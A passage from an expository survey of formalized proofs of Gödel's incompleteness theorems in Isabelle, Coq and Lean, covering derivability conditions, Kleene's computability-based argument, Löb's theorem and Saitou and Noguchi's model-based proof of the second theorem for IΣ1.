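T proves that J and J′ are equivalent, but they are different sentences with different codes. When Popescu and Traytel checked the proof in Isabelle, they found that the proof treats J and J′ as the same sentence. The fixed point is J, but the stronger D3 gives J′ → □J′. Line 2 therefore yields only J → □J′, but line 3 requires □J.

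Their 2019 paper repairs the proof by requiring real function terms, which leave only one way to write the sentence. The 2021 article adds a second repair, which keeps pseudo-terms but requires a new condition: if T ⊢ φ ↔ ψ, then T ⊢ □φ → □ψ. This condition follows from D1 and D2, so with this repair Jeroslow's argument still uses a weak form of D2, the condition it was meant to avoid.

Popescu and Traytel call the theorem incorrect under its original assumptions, but they demonstrate only a gap in the proof, since they give no example of a logic that meets the assumptions and violates the conclusion. The result holds for PA and its extensions. Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, proves it without special function terms by choosing a Σ1 sentence J with T ⊢ J ↔ □¬J. If T proves σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ, then it proves J → □J, because J is Σ1.

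But this saves little work, because provable Σ1-completeness is the hard part of the usual route to D3. Paulson's proof of it used D2 in the cases for connectives and quantifiers, so he would have had to prove D2 even if the final theorem did not require it. Kurahashi improves an argument by Wilfried Buchholz to derive provable Σ1-completeness from D1 and a rule weaker than D2: if T proves φ(x) → ψ(x) for all x, then T proves, for all x, that if φ is provable of the numeral for x, so is ψ.

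### Three ways to express consistency

Jeroslow's theorem also has a weaker conclusion than the standard one. Its conclusion is that the theory cannot prove that no formula is provable together with its negation, while the standard conclusion is that the theory cannot prove ¬□⊥. Given D1, Jeroslow's statement implies ¬□⊥, because ¬⊥ is provable and so ⊥ is not. The converse can fail, so a theory might prove ¬□⊥ without proving Jeroslow's statement.

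Kurahashi constructs a Σ1 formula that satisfies D1 and provable Σ1-completeness, and for which T proves ¬□⊥. Jeroslow's theorem applies to this formula, but the conclusion of the standard theorem is false for it. In 1931 Gödel used a still weaker statement of consistency, that some formula is unprovable. Kurahashi shows that T can prove this statement even for a formula that satisfies D1, D2 and D3.

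To get the standard conclusion from Jeroslow's argument, Popescu and Traytel add the condition

T ⊢ □φ ∧ □ψ → □(φ ∧ ψ)

and the rule about equivalent sentences. From □J and □¬J, T can then infer □(J ∧ ¬J), and hence □⊥. A proof of ¬□⊥ is therefore enough for line 4.

The 2019 version had a stronger rule: if T ⊢ φ → ψ, then T ⊢ □φ → □ψ. Together with the condition on conjunctions, this implies D2, so the 2019 version did not avoid D2. From □φ and □(φ → ψ), one can derive □(φ ∧ (φ → ψ)) in T, and the rule then gives □ψ. The 2021 rule covers only equivalent sentences, which blocks the last step because ψ is not in general equivalent to φ ∧ (φ → ψ).

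### Instances and their cost

An abstract theorem is useless if no logic can meet its assumptions, and a proof assistant does not detect this. Popescu and Traytel ran into this problem with Jeroslow's fixed point. Sledgehammer, Isabelle's automatic proof tool, proved a better version than they had expected, in which a numeral was the code of the sentence containing it. Jeroslow's notation had misled them into confusing a function with the formula that represents it, so their assumption required a computable function that cannot exist.

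Popescu and Traytel tested the framework on HF, using the lemmas Paulson had proved. Recovering both of his incompleteness theorems for extensions of HF by finitely many true axioms took about 400 lines.

Replacing truth with consistency in the second theorem was much harder, because Paulson's proofs of some of the required conditions relied on truth. For D1, he had used the theorem that HF proves every true Σ sentence. That theorem depended on soundness because of how he defined Σ sentences. Popescu and Traytel replaced every such argument with a derivation inside HF. They copied Paulson's 12,300 lines, removed about 5,000 and wrote about as many new ones, ending with 12,800.

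Popescu and Traytel did not make the same improvement to Paulson's first theorem. That would require HF to refute every false statement of the form "n codes a proof of φ", and Paulson had shown only that HF proves the true ones. They were confident that HF can refute the false ones but expected the proof of this to be "very laborious".

The development has about 28,000 lines. The general theory of syntax takes 9,200, and all the abstract versions of both theorems take only 4,000. Proving the second theorem for consistent extensions of HF takes more than three times as many lines as the abstract versions. For Q, a further 1,600 lines establish only the assumptions about syntax, provability and order, without any coding of formulas.

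Each new theory therefore still needs its own proofs of D1, D2 and D3. Popescu and Traytel hoped to move more of the lemmas behind these conditions to the abstract level, but left this to future work.

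## Proofs of the first theorem from computability theory, and where they stop

The proofs described so far all use a diagonal sentence, so each needs a formula that expresses substitution. In 1936, Alan Turing noted a different way to prove incompleteness. The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm can do this for every program. If an axiomatizable theory is complete, an algorithm can settle any sentence by going through all proofs until it finds one of the sentence or of its negation. If the theory also expressed the halting problem correctly, this algorithm would solve the halting problem, so no such theory can be complete.

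Textbooks describe the algorithms in such arguments informally, but a proof assistant would normally require each one to be written as a Turing machine or something equally cumbersome. Between 2021 and 2023, Dominik Kirst, Marc Hermes and Benjamin Peters found a way to avoid this in Coq.

### Computability without machines

Their method is synthetic computability, which Fred Richman and Andrej Bauer developed. It relies on a fact about constructive type theories such as Coq's: every function one can define in them without extra axioms is computable. The definitions therefore do not have to mention machines:

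- A set is decidable if some function returns "true" on its members and "false" on everything else.
- A set is enumerable if some function lists its members.
- A partial function, which may run forever on some inputs, is an ordinary function of an input x and a number of steps n. It returns either a value or "nothing yet", and never two different values for the same x.

O'Connor had to prove that substitution and proof checking are primitive recursive. Here, defining them in Coq is enough.

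However, Coq cannot prove that all its functions are computable. Its type theory is also compatible with classical axioms under which every set has a decision function, so without a further axiom Coq cannot prove that any problem is undecidable.

Kirst and Hermes did not use such an axiom and proved a weaker theorem. *Gödel's Theorem Without Tears* (Kirst and Peters, 2023) restates it for PA using Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers, such as x² = 2y² + 1. If an equation has a solution, even Q can prove this by checking the solution. If PA were complete, a search through its proofs would therefore decide whether any given equation has a solution. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can do this.

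This version has three weaknesses. It derives an algorithm that cannot exist rather than a contradiction in Coq. It does not produce an undecidable sentence. It also applies only to sound theories, because an unsound theory may prove that an equation has a solution when it has none.

### Kleene's argument

Kirst and Peters removed all three weaknesses by following an argument by Stephen Kleene. They assume a form of Church's thesis called EPF, for "enumerability of partial functions". Under this axiom, there is a universal partial function Θ such that every partial function f from numbers to numbers has a code c for which Θ(c, x) agrees with f(x) for every x. EPF is a precise statement about the functions in Coq, unlike the Church–Turing thesis, which is about the intuitive notion of computability.

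Let K₁ be the set of numbers x for which Θ(x, x) returns 1, and K₀ the set for which it returns 0. These sets are recursively inseparable, meaning that no function that always halts can return 1 on all of K₁ and 0 on all of K₀. The proof also finds an input on which any attempt fails:

1. Let s be a partial function that returns 1 on K₁ and 0 on K₀. On other numbers it may return either value or run forever.
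2. Define f(x) to be 0 if s(x) = 1, and 1 if s(x) = 0. If s(x) runs forever, so does f(x). By EPF, f has a code c.
3. If s(c) = 1, then f(c) = 0, so Θ(c, c) = 0 and c is in K₀. But then s(c) = 0, a contradiction.
4. If s(c) = 0, then f(c) = 1, so c is in K₁. But then s(c) = 1, a contradiction.
5. So s runs forever on c.

Suppose a theory S has a sentence r(x) for each number x, and that S proves r(x) when x is in K₁ and refutes it when x is in K₀. Let T be any consistent, axiomatizable extension of S, and let s(x) search through T's proofs, returning 1 if it finds a proof of r(x) and 0 if it finds a proof of ¬r(x). If T were complete, s would always halt and separate K₁ from K₀. Step 5 shows that s runs forever on a particular input c, so T neither proves nor refutes r(c).

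The argument works even if T proves false sentences, because it uses only the proofs that T inherits from S and never infers from a proof of r(x) in T that x is in K₁. The result is therefore as strong as Rosser's. The proof does not need the diagonal lemma, because applying the function f to its own code provides the self-reference.

The abstract theorem assumes far less about syntax than Popescu and Traytel's framework. It needs a type of sentences, a negation operation and a consistent, enumerable set of provable sentences, but no terms, quantifiers or substitution. Kirst and Peters call the work on this part "remarkably unremarkable", and the proof takes about 200 lines of Coq.

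### What Q has to supply

To apply the theorem to Q, one needs suitable sentences r(x). EPF does not provide them, because it does not connect Θ with anything that Q can express. Kirst and Peters therefore first assume a stronger axiom, CT_Q, which Hermes and Kirst had introduced for functions that always halt. It states that for every partial function f there is a Σ1 formula φ(x, y) such that, for all numbers n and m,

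f(n) = m if and only if Q ⊢ ∀y (φ(n̄, y) ↔ y = m̄).

CT_Q implies EPF, since a universal function can search Q's proofs for one that establishes the value of f(n). Applying CT_Q to the function that sends x to Θ(x, x) gives a formula φ, and r(x) is the sentence φ(x̄, 1̄). If Θ(x, x) = 1, Q proves r(x). If Θ(x, x) = 0, Q proves that 0 is the only value, and so refutes r(x). Hence every consistent, axiomatizable extension of Q has an undecidable sentence of the form r(c). This sentence is false, because it is Σ1 and Q proves every true Σ1 sentence.

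CT_Q assumes the representability that O'Connor proved by hand, and Kirst and Peters acknowledge that it bypasses much of the work. They therefore derive it from a more standard axiom, EPF_μ, in which Θ is an interpreter for the μ-recursive functions. These are the functions obtained by adding unbounded search to the primitive recursive ones. The derivation has three steps:

1. The DPRM theorem, named after Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam, Julia Robinson and Matiyasevich, turns any enumerable relation into a polynomial equation. For a given f, it yields an equation that has a solution exactly when f(x) = y. Dominique Larchey-Wendling and Yannick Forster had already mechanized this theorem in Coq.
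2. Kirst and Hermes's earlier work shows that Q proves the equation has a solution exactly when it has one. After some rewriting, the formula becomes ∃k ψ(x, y, k), where Q can prove or refute every particular case of ψ.
3. Q may still fail to refute the formula for a wrong value of y. A variant of Rosser's trick fixes this by accepting a pair (y, k) only if every pair (y′, k′) that satisfies ψ and has y′ + k′ ≤ y + k also has y′ = y.

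To justify the last step, suppose (y, k) is an accepted pair of particular numbers and (y′, k′) is any other accepted pair. Q proves that one of the two sums is at most the other. The condition on the pair with the larger sum then gives y′ = y.

Most of the coding takes place in the proof of the DPRM theorem, which turns computations into equations. That proof is in Coq, with unrestricted induction, and its result can be stated using only addition, multiplication and ∃. Kirst and Peters thus avoid proving facts about the β-function in Q. They note that the DPRM theorem is much stronger and harder to prove than necessary, and that a direct encoding of a machine model would be enough.

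Applying the abstract theorem to Q added about 2,500 lines to the existing libraries. Almost half of them show that Q can settle bounded quantifiers and prove every true Σ1 sentence. Even merging two existential quantifiers takes care. The natural method bounds both x and y by z = x + y, but Q does not prove that addition is commutative, so the formula has to express x ≤ z and y ≤ z in different ways.

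The final theorem assumes the axiom EPF_μ. Researchers have shown equivalent axioms to be consistent with closely related type theories, but Kirst and Peters knew of no such proof for EPF_μ in Coq's own theory. Forster's *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* (2020) examines this family of axioms. The lack of a consistency proof gives little reason to doubt the incompleteness of Q, which O'Connor's methods establish without the axiom. Proving that the particular functions in the argument are μ-recursive would remove the need for the axiom, but the argument would lose some of its simplicity.

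### External and internal provability

Kirst and Peters recognized that Kleene's argument does not lay the groundwork for proving the second theorem. In a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, Bailitis (2024) investigated how far Church's thesis could help with that proof.

The thesis distinguishes two kinds of provability predicate. An external predicate satisfies D1. If the converse also holds, the predicate is sound and picks out exactly the theorems of T. An internal predicate is sound and also satisfies D2 and D3, which make it possible to reason in T about T's proofs in general.

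CT_Q readily yields external predicates. The set of codes of T's theorems is enumerable, so if T extends Q and is Σ1-sound, some Σ1 formula represents it. CT_Q also gives the diagonal lemma easily. The function that takes the code of φ(x) to the code of φ(⌜φ⌝) is an ordinary Coq function on numbers, so the axiom supplies a formula for it. The rest of the proof follows the usual construction, without the trace trees O'Connor needed for substitution. Tarski's theorem is then a short corollary.

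To prove the first theorem in Rosser's form, Bailitis takes a formula P(x) that separates the provable sentences of a consistent theory T from the refutable ones. T proves P(⌜φ⌝) if it proves φ, and proves ¬P(⌜φ⌝) if it refutes φ. Let G be a sentence with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬P(⌜G⌝). The usual argument shows that T does not prove G. Consistency alone rules out T refuting G, because T would then prove ¬P(⌜G⌝) and hence G.

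But P does not give the second theorem, for the same reason as Rosser's predicate: T proves ¬P(⌜⊥⌝).

### Why Church's thesis does not give D2 and D3

For a long time, Bailitis conjectured that a predicate of the form "there is a proof of x" would satisfy all three conditions if CT_Q supplied the formula for "w is a proof of x". A construction by Andrzej Mostowski shows that this does not follow. Suppose Prf(w, x) correctly identifies the proofs of a consistent theory T, and replace it by

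Prf(w, x) ∧ x ≠ ⌜⊥⌝.

Since ⊥ has no proof, the new formula identifies the same proofs as the original and meets the same external specification. But T trivially proves that no w satisfies it when x is ⌜⊥⌝. D2 fails because it requires proofs of φ and φ → ⊥ to yield a proof of ⊥, which the new formula excludes by definition. An argument from the external specification alone would apply to both formulas, so it cannot establish D2.

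CT_Q is still not enough to prove D2 if one defines proofs explicitly as lists of formulas and uses CT_Q only for operations such as joining two lists. D2 concerns arbitrary proofs, whereas CT_Q guarantees only that the formula for joining lists works for particular lists. For the successor function, for example, CT_Q gives a formula φ(x, y) such that Q proves φ(0̄, 1̄), φ(1̄, 2̄) and so on, but it does not guarantee that Q proves ∀x φ(x, Sx).

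The remedy is to use formulas for which T also proves general laws, including the equations that define a function by recursion. PA has such formulas for every primitive recursive function, but Bailitis judged that mechanizing this was too much for a bachelor's thesis.

### Adding lists to Peano arithmetic

Bailitis instead extended the language of PA with symbols for the empty list, adding an entry at the front, joining lists, length and looking up an entry. Another function symbol takes the codes of φ and ψ to the code of φ → ψ, and a predicate A(x) expresses that x codes an axiom. New axioms describe how these symbols behave. For example, the length of two joined lists is the sum of their lengths. These laws hold for variables, which CT_Q could not guarantee.

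In this theory, x is provable if some nonempty list ends in x and each entry either satisfies A or follows from two earlier entries by the rule that φ and φ → ψ give ψ. Bailitis proved D2 by joining the lists for φ and φ → ψ and adding ⌜ψ⌝ at the end. D1 then follows by induction on the proof of φ, since an axiom gives a list with one entry and D2 covers each use of the rule.

The proof of D2 still required deriving dozens of small lemmas about arithmetic and lists inside the extended theory, some of them by induction. Mark Koch had built a tool that lets a Coq user carry out such derivations with commands similar to Coq's own, and Bailitis thought the proof would probably have been impossible without it. The file that defines the provability predicate takes over 30 minutes to compile.

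D3 remained unproved. The usual proof requires the codes of numerals and substitution into coded formulas, and the new symbols cover neither. Bailitis suggested adding symbols for both, following a 2024 book by Volker Halbach and Graham Leigh, but expected that some tedious facts about substitution would still need proof. The thesis also leaves open whether the new predicate is sound, because it does not define truth for the extended language.

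### Löb's theorem in Coq and Isabelle

Without D3, the Coq version of Löb's theorem is conditional: it holds for any theory with the diagonal lemma and a predicate that satisfies D1, D2 and D3. Bailitis also proved a version inside T:

T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

This follows from the eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem given earlier, where L satisfies T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ) and line 7 is T ⊢ □L → □φ. By line 7, T proves that □φ → φ implies □L → φ, which is equivalent in T to L. D1 and D2 then give T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □L, and applying line 7 again completes the proof.

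In Isabelle, Paulson's predicate for HF already satisfied all three conditions. Bailitis added just over 100 lines to Paulson's development and obtained Löb's theorem for HF with no conditions left to prove. The only earlier machine-checked version Bailitis knew of was the one Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein proved for dependent type theory in Agda in 2016.

*Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq* (Bailitis, Kirst and Forster, 2025), presented at a conference in Glasgow, describes the Coq work and again derives Löb's theorem for any internal predicate. Saitou and Noguchi have since proved Löb's theorem in Lean for theories of arithmetic that contain IΣ1.

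## The second theorem inside arithmetic, in Lean

Bailitis's provability predicate for arithmetic satisfied D1 and D2, but D3 remained unproved. Shogo Saitou of Tohoku University and Mashu Noguchi of Kobe University proved all three conditions in Lean for ordinary theories of arithmetic, without Church's thesis or extra symbols for lists. Their project, Formalized Formal Logic, had complete proofs of both incompleteness theorems on 4 September 2024. Saitou (Palalansoukî online) announced them to other Lean users that day in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Palalansoukî, 2024). Saitou and Noguchi published a full account in September 2026. They used a language model for some later parts of the project, but neither incompleteness proof contained AI-generated code.

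### The two theorems in Lean

The object theories use the symbols 0, 1, +, ×, < and =. Lean has checked these statements about a theory T in that language:

- First theorem: if T is Δ1-definable, Σ1-sound and contains R0, then there is a sentence that T neither proves nor refutes.
- Second theorem: if T is Δ1-definable, consistent and contains IΣ1, then T ⊬ Con(T). If T is also Σ1-sound, then T ⊬ ¬Con(T).

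"Δ1-definable" takes the place of "axiomatizable" here. It means that one Σ1 formula defines the axioms of T and another defines everything that is not an axiom, so a search can determine whether a given sentence is an axiom. Saitou and Noguchi also proved in Lean that IΣ1 and PA are Σ1-sound and Δ1-definable, so both theorems apply to these two theories with no hypotheses left to check.

The proof of the first theorem does not use the diagonal lemma:

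1. Let S be any set of numbers that an algorithm can list. Then there is a formula ρ(x) such that n is in S if and only if T ⊢ ρ(n̄).
2. Let D be the set of codes of formulas φ(x) for which T ⊢ ¬φ(⌜φ⌝). An algorithm can list D by going through the proofs of T, so some formula ρ represents D in the sense of step 1.
3. Apply this to the code of ρ itself. T ⊢ ρ(⌜ρ⌝) if and only if ⌜ρ⌝ is in D, which means that T ⊢ ¬ρ(⌜ρ⌝).
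4. T therefore proves both ρ(⌜ρ⌝) and its negation, or neither. Since T is consistent, it proves neither.

Step 1 needs Σ1-soundness, because a theory without it might prove ρ(n̄) for some n outside S. The argument substitutes a code into a formula only in the definition of D, which is given in Lean, so R0 does not have to prove anything about substitution.

The second theorem does require such reasoning inside the object theory. Saitou and Noguchi describe two difficulties with doing this directly. First, derivations in a formal calculus become unmanageable once the formulas are complicated. For D2 and D3, the formulas are themselves about derivations, so the user would be working in a calculus inside a calculus inside Lean. Second, there is no single natural way to code formulas. Gödel's prime powers, O'Connor's pairs and Paulson's nested sets all work, but each requires its own technical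 lemmas, which the object theory has to prove.

### Proving a theorem of IΣ1 without writing a derivation

Their solution uses Gödel's completeness theorem for first-order logic, which states that a sentence true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. (Here "complete" describes the rules of logic, not whether a theory proves or refutes every sentence.) A model of IΣ1 is any collection of objects with its own 0, 1, addition, multiplication and order that satisfies the axioms of IΣ1. To show that IΣ1 ⊢ φ, it is therefore enough to take an arbitrary model V of IΣ1 and prove that φ is true in V, which is an ordinary Lean proof about a mathematical structure.

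The handbook of Formalized Formal Logic illustrates the method with the statement that 2^x exists for every x. The language has no symbol for powers, so one first needs a formula exp(x, y) that expresses "y = 2^x". The proof then has four steps:

1. Define a relation "y is the x-th power of 2" on V, and check that exp defines it.
2. Show that 1 is the power for 0, and that if y is the power for x, then 2y is the power for x + 1.
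3. Conclude by induction that every x in V has a power. IΣ1 allows this induction because "there is a y such that exp(x, y)" is a Σ1 formula.
4. Since V was arbitrary, ∀x∃y exp(x, y) is true in every model of IΣ1. By the completeness theorem, IΣ1 proves it.

Saitou and Noguchi print exp in full, and it is a dense block of nested quantifiers. A direct derivation would start from an instance of the induction axiom containing four copies of this formula, unpack them with the quantifier rules, and derive each small fact about 2y from the axioms. In the model V, y is a Lean variable, and the user can apply the algebraic lemmas in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. New functions are also easier to add in V, because the user can define them directly. A calculus needs a new symbol and defining axioms for each function, or a formula that stands in for it.

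Formulas in the Lean development suit this way of working because, although their bound variables are de Bruijn indices, their free variables can come from any type, including the elements of V. If φ(x) is a formula and a is an element of V, then φ(a) is also a formula in Lean.

Besides copies of the ordinary numbers, V may contain elements larger than every numeral, so Lean's own induction on the natural numbers does not cover all of V. The only induction available is the one that the axioms of IΣ1 provide. It applies only to properties that a formula of the right complexity can define, so each use requires a proof of definability. Saitou and Noguchi automated most of these proofs with Aesop, a general search tool for Lean, which can usually determine a relation's complexity from its definition. Users then have to write out the defining formula only when it matters for its own sake.

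Con(T) must be the same sentence in every model, because the second theorem is about a single sentence that T does not prove. The relations used to define it, such as "d codes a proof of φ", therefore need explicit formulas that do not depend on V.

### Powers of two with bounded quantifiers

The first construction is exp, a Σ0 formula, meaning that all of its quantifiers are bounded, as in "there is a z < y". Haim Gaifman and Costas Dimitracopoulos had shown that such a formula exists.

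The obvious definition of y = 2ˣ is "there is a sequence that starts with 1, doubles at every step and reaches y after x steps", but no fixed polynomial in y can bound the code for that sequence. The code is at least roughly as large as the product of the sequence's terms, and as x grows, the product becomes a higher and higher power of y. For 2⁵ = 32, the sequence is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and the product is 32³.

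Palalansoukî explains that the proof instead uses a recursion due to Samuel Buss:

- 2⁰ = 1
- 2^(2n) = 2^n × 2^n
- 2^(2n+1) = 2 × 2^n × 2^n

This halves the exponent at each step. For 2⁵, the exponents are 5, 2, 1 and 0, and the powers are 32, 4, 2 and 1. Their product is 256, less than 32². In general, the product is at most y², because the exponents add up to at most 2x. A code for this shorter record can therefore stay below a fixed polynomial in y. The record still has to be coded using only addition and multiplication, and Palalansoukî describes the full proof as technically quite complex.

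IΣ0, which allows induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers, proves the basic laws of exp, such as the doubling law used above. It does not prove that every x has a power, so the proof of that statement uses IΣ1.

### Numbers that behave like sets

With powers of two available, IΣ1 can describe the binary digits of a number, and with them the correspondence between sets and numbers that Paulson used to compare HF with PA. It is due to Wilhelm Ackermann, and it treats every number as a finite set:

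x ∈ y if and only if bit x of y is 1,

where bit 0 is the rightmost. For example, 5 is 101 in binary. Bits 0 and 2 are 1, so 5 = {0, 2}. Since 0 is the empty set and 2 = {1} = {{0}}, the number 5 written out in full is {∅, {{∅}}}.

Set operations become arithmetic. Adding the member 1 to {0, 2} means adding 2¹ to 5, which gives 7, or {0, 1, 2}. The main general law is that if P is a Σ1 property and a is any number, there is a number s < 2^a whose members are exactly the numbers below a that have P. For a = 5 and the property of being even, s is {0, 2, 4}, or 1 + 4 + 16 = 21.

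From here the development can copy ordinary set theory. A function is a set of pairs, and a sequence is a function whose domain is {0, 1, …, n − 1} for some n. The Lean proof thus has the convenience that Paulson found in HF while working in a theory of arithmetic, but it has to construct exp first.

Sequences make it possible to define functions by recursion. If the starting value and the rule for getting f(x + 1) from f(x) are both Σ1-definable, a general theorem gives a Σ1-definable function f on all of V.

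### Terms, formulas and proofs as fixed points

Lean already has types of formulas and proofs, but they are not enough for reasoning about provability in V. If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), so by the completeness theorem Con(PA) is false in some model of PA. That model has an element satisfying the formula for "d codes a proof of 0 = 1", although no such proof exists. In V, Con(T) is a statement about all the elements that satisfy the formula for "proof", including any that do not code actual proofs, so the development has to define "term", "formula" and "proof" within V.

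Shankar, O'Connor and Paulson each did comparable work separately for every notion. Saitou and Noguchi use one general theorem, a version of the Knaster–Tarski fixed-point theorem. Call any subset of V a class, and let Φ be an operation that turns one class into another. Formalized Formal Logic gives the operation for terms, where Φ(C) contains

- the code of every variable, and
- the code of f(t₁, …, tₖ) for every function symbol f, if the codes of t₁, …, tₖ are all in C.

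A class that Φ leaves unchanged contains the variables and is closed under the function symbols, and everything in it arises in one of these two ways. The theorem produces such a class, Fix, under three conditions:

1. Definability: when C is a finite set coded by a number c, a Δ1 formula expresses "x is in Φ(C)".
2. Monotonicity: if C is contained in C′, then Φ(C) is contained in Φ(C′).
3. Finiteness: if x is in Φ(C), then x is already in Φ of the part of C below some number m.

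Building the class in stages shows why these conditions are enough. Let F₀ be empty, and let Fₛ₊₁ be the set of all x ≤ s in Φ(Fₛ). Each stage is a finite set, so a number codes it, and recursion defines the sequence of stages. Fix is the class of all x that appear at some stage. "There is a stage that contains x" is a Σ1 formula, and the finiteness condition ensures that Fix includes every element of Φ(Fix).

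Terms satisfy a stronger condition, that whether x is a term depends only on elements below x, because the code of f(t₁, …, tₖ) is larger than the codes of t₁, …, tₖ. If x is a term, it appears by stage x + 1, so checking that stage decides whether x is a term. The class of terms is therefore Δ1 as well as Σ1.

The stronger condition also gives an induction principle. To prove that all terms in V have some Σ1 or Π1 property (a Π1 formula is the negation of a Σ1 formula), it is enough to show that variables have it and that f(t₁, …, tₖ) has it whenever t₁, …, tₖ do. This is the usual textbook argument, but its conclusion also covers elements of V that correspond to no actual term. The same theorem, applied to different operations, gives formulas and proofs. Substitution and the other operations on syntax are then defined by recursion, without O'Connor's trees or Paulson's separate sequence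 for each computation.

The Lean code splits the data for each fixed point into two parts. A Blueprint is a model-independent formula that expresses "x is in Φ(C)". A Construction is the operation Φ on a particular model V, together with proofs that the formula defines Φ and that Φ is monotone. An explicit formula for Fix can be built from the Blueprint alone, so the development obtains a single formula for "d codes a proof of φ", and hence single sentences □φ and Con(T), even though nearly all of the proofs take place in V.

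### The derivability conditions in a model

In V, each condition becomes a statement about elements of V:

- D1: if T ⊢ φ, then V contains a coded proof of φ. Lean's ordinary induction is enough here, because the proof of φ is an actual finite object.
- D2: if V contains coded proofs of φ → ψ and of φ, it contains a coded proof of ψ. The user takes the two elements and combines them into a third.
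- D3: if V contains a coded proof of φ, it contains a coded proof of □φ.

By the completeness theorem, each of these is also a theorem of IΣ1. D2 is the clearest example of the work this method saves. Paulson and Bailitis had to derive laws about joining sequences inside the object theory, whereas Saitou and Noguchi prove the corresponding laws as facts about V.

The proof of D3 follows the usual route through provable Σ1-completeness, showing that if a Σ1 sentence σ is true in V, then V contains a coded proof of σ. As in Paulson's proof, the argument has to handle formulas with free variables, whose values here are elements of V. Each element has exactly one numeral in V, so the argument doesn't need Paulson's relation between a set and its many names. For example, if a + b = c in V, induction on b gives a coded proof of the equation between the numerals of a, b and c. IΣ1 allows this induction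 even when b is larger than every ordinary number, because the property "there is a coded proof of this equation" is Σ1.

The Lean statements also distinguish the theory used to reason about proofs, IΣ1, from the theory T whose proofs are being studied. IΣ1 proves all three conditions for any T, except that D3 requires T to contain PA⁻, a finite list of basic laws of addition, multiplication and order, without induction. T needs these laws to carry out calculations, and IΣ1 proves that the calculations always succeed.

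The proof of the diagonal lemma follows the general construction almost exactly, and it is short because substitution is already a defined function on V. Formalized Formal Logic's *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* then derives T ⊢ Con(T) ↔ G, where G is Gödel's sentence. The second theorem follows because T does not prove G.

### An interface for provability predicates

Saitou and Noguchi kept the final arguments separate from this construction. Like Popescu and Traytel, they proved abstract versions of the theorems first. Their definition involves two theories, T₀ and T. A provability predicate is any formula □ such that if T ⊢ φ, then T₀ ⊢ □φ, so D1 is part of the definition. Everything else is an optional condition. Besides D2 and D3, there are two more:

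- Kreisel's condition: if T ⊢ □φ, then T ⊢ φ.
- Rosser's condition: if T ⊢ ¬φ, then T₀ ⊢ ¬□φ.

Kreisel's condition is the converse of D1 when the two theories coincide. For the standard provability predicate, it can replace Σ1-soundness as an assumption, but its definition does not involve truth.

Assume that T is consistent and contains T₀, and that T₀ has the diagonal lemma. Let G be the diagonal sentence for ¬□, and let Con be ¬□⊥.

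| Conditions on □ besides D1 | What follows |
|---|---|
| none | T does not prove G |
| Kreisel's | T neither proves nor refutes G |
| D2 and D3 | T does not prove Con, and Löb's theorem holds |
| D2, D3 and Kreisel's | T neither proves nor refutes Con |
| Rosser's | T neither proves nor refutes G, but T proves Con |

The third and fifth rows cannot both apply, so no predicate for a consistent theory satisfies D2, D3 and Rosser's condition together.

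The fifth row gives Rosser's form of the first theorem for every consistent, Δ1-definable extension of IΣ1. This result neither implies nor follows from the version for R0. It assumes consistency instead of Σ1-soundness, but it requires a stronger base theory because the Lean proof of the diagonal lemma assumes IΣ1.

Popescu and Traytel found a gap in Jeroslow's proof of his version of the second theorem, which comes from the function that negates a code. Saitou and Noguchi avoid this function by adding a second predicate, for refutability, with its own version of D1: if T ⊢ ¬φ, then T₀ proves that φ is refutable. J is a sentence equivalent to the statement that J is refutable. If T₀ ⊢ J → □J, then T does not prove that no sentence is both provable and refutable. For the standard predicates, this hypothesis follows from provable Σ1-completeness and D2, so the theorem holds for every consistent,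 Δ1-definable extension of IΣ1. Popescu and Traytel had checked Jeroslow's version only at the abstract level.

Rosser's form also has a consequence for the way a theory orders its sentences. Count two sentences as the same if T proves them equivalent, and put φ below ψ if T proves φ → ψ but not the converse. Then there is always a third sentence strictly between them. To find one, add ψ and ¬φ to T as axioms. The result is consistent, so it leaves some sentence R undecided, and φ ∨ (ψ ∧ R) lies strictly between φ and ψ. A standard theorem about countable Boolean algebras then implies that any two consistent, Δ1-definable extensions of IΣ1 order their sentences in the same pattern. Lean has checked this for theories as different in strength as IΣ1 and PA. To tell such theories apart by structure alone, one has to add □ to the picture, which is the subject of provability logic. (Saitou and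 Noguchi also mechanized the main theorem of that field, due to Robert Solovay.)

### Recursively enumerable theories and other gaps

A theory is recursively enumerable if an algorithm can list its axioms, but it need not be Δ1-definable, because there may be no algorithm that decides whether a given sentence is an axiom. William Craig found a way to replace the axioms of such a theory with a decidable set that has the same consequences. In one version, the n-th axiom on the list becomes a conjunction of n copies of itself. An algorithm can then test whether a sentence is in the new set by counting the copies and running the listing that far to check for a match.

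Saitou and Noguchi used Craig's method to extend Rosser's form of the first theorem to every consistent, recursively enumerable extension T of IΣ1. For the second theorem, they proved only T ⊬ Con(Tᶜ), where Tᶜ is the theory whose axioms Craig's method produces. T and Tᶜ prove the same sentences, but as with Feferman's predicate, this does not settle whether T proves the two consistency statements equivalent. Replacing Con(Tᶜ) with Con(T) would require showing that T itself proves the two theories equivalent, which means carrying out Craig's method inside arithmetic. The gap does not affect theories such as PA, whose usual axioms are already Δ1-definable.

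A second gap is that the project does not yet have partial truth predicates, formulas that each define the true sentences of one fixed level of quantifier complexity. Tarski's theorem, which the project also proves, does not rule out these formulas. Without them, the project cannot prove that PA has no finite set of axioms, and a few of its results in provability logic still contain "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. The proofs of the two incompleteness theorems do not contain "sorry".

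The theorems also apply only to the language of arithmetic. To cover set theory, the project would need a general account of interpretations, which translate the sentences of one theory into those of another. Saitou and Noguchi know of no such account in any proof assistant. With one, they expect to obtain incompleteness for the set theory ZF from the fact that ZF interprets PA, without repeating the coding.

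### Relation to Mathlib

The project does not use Mathlib's definitions of first-order formulas and models. Palalansoukî chose a proof system called the Tait calculus because it has few rules, and this calculus requires formulas in which negation is not a basic operation. The formulas are built from atomic formulas and their negations using "and", "or" and quantifiers, and a definition pushes any other negation inward, so that ¬∀x A becomes ∃x ¬A. The project also treats equality as a relation symbol with its own axioms, whereas Mathlib builds it into every language.

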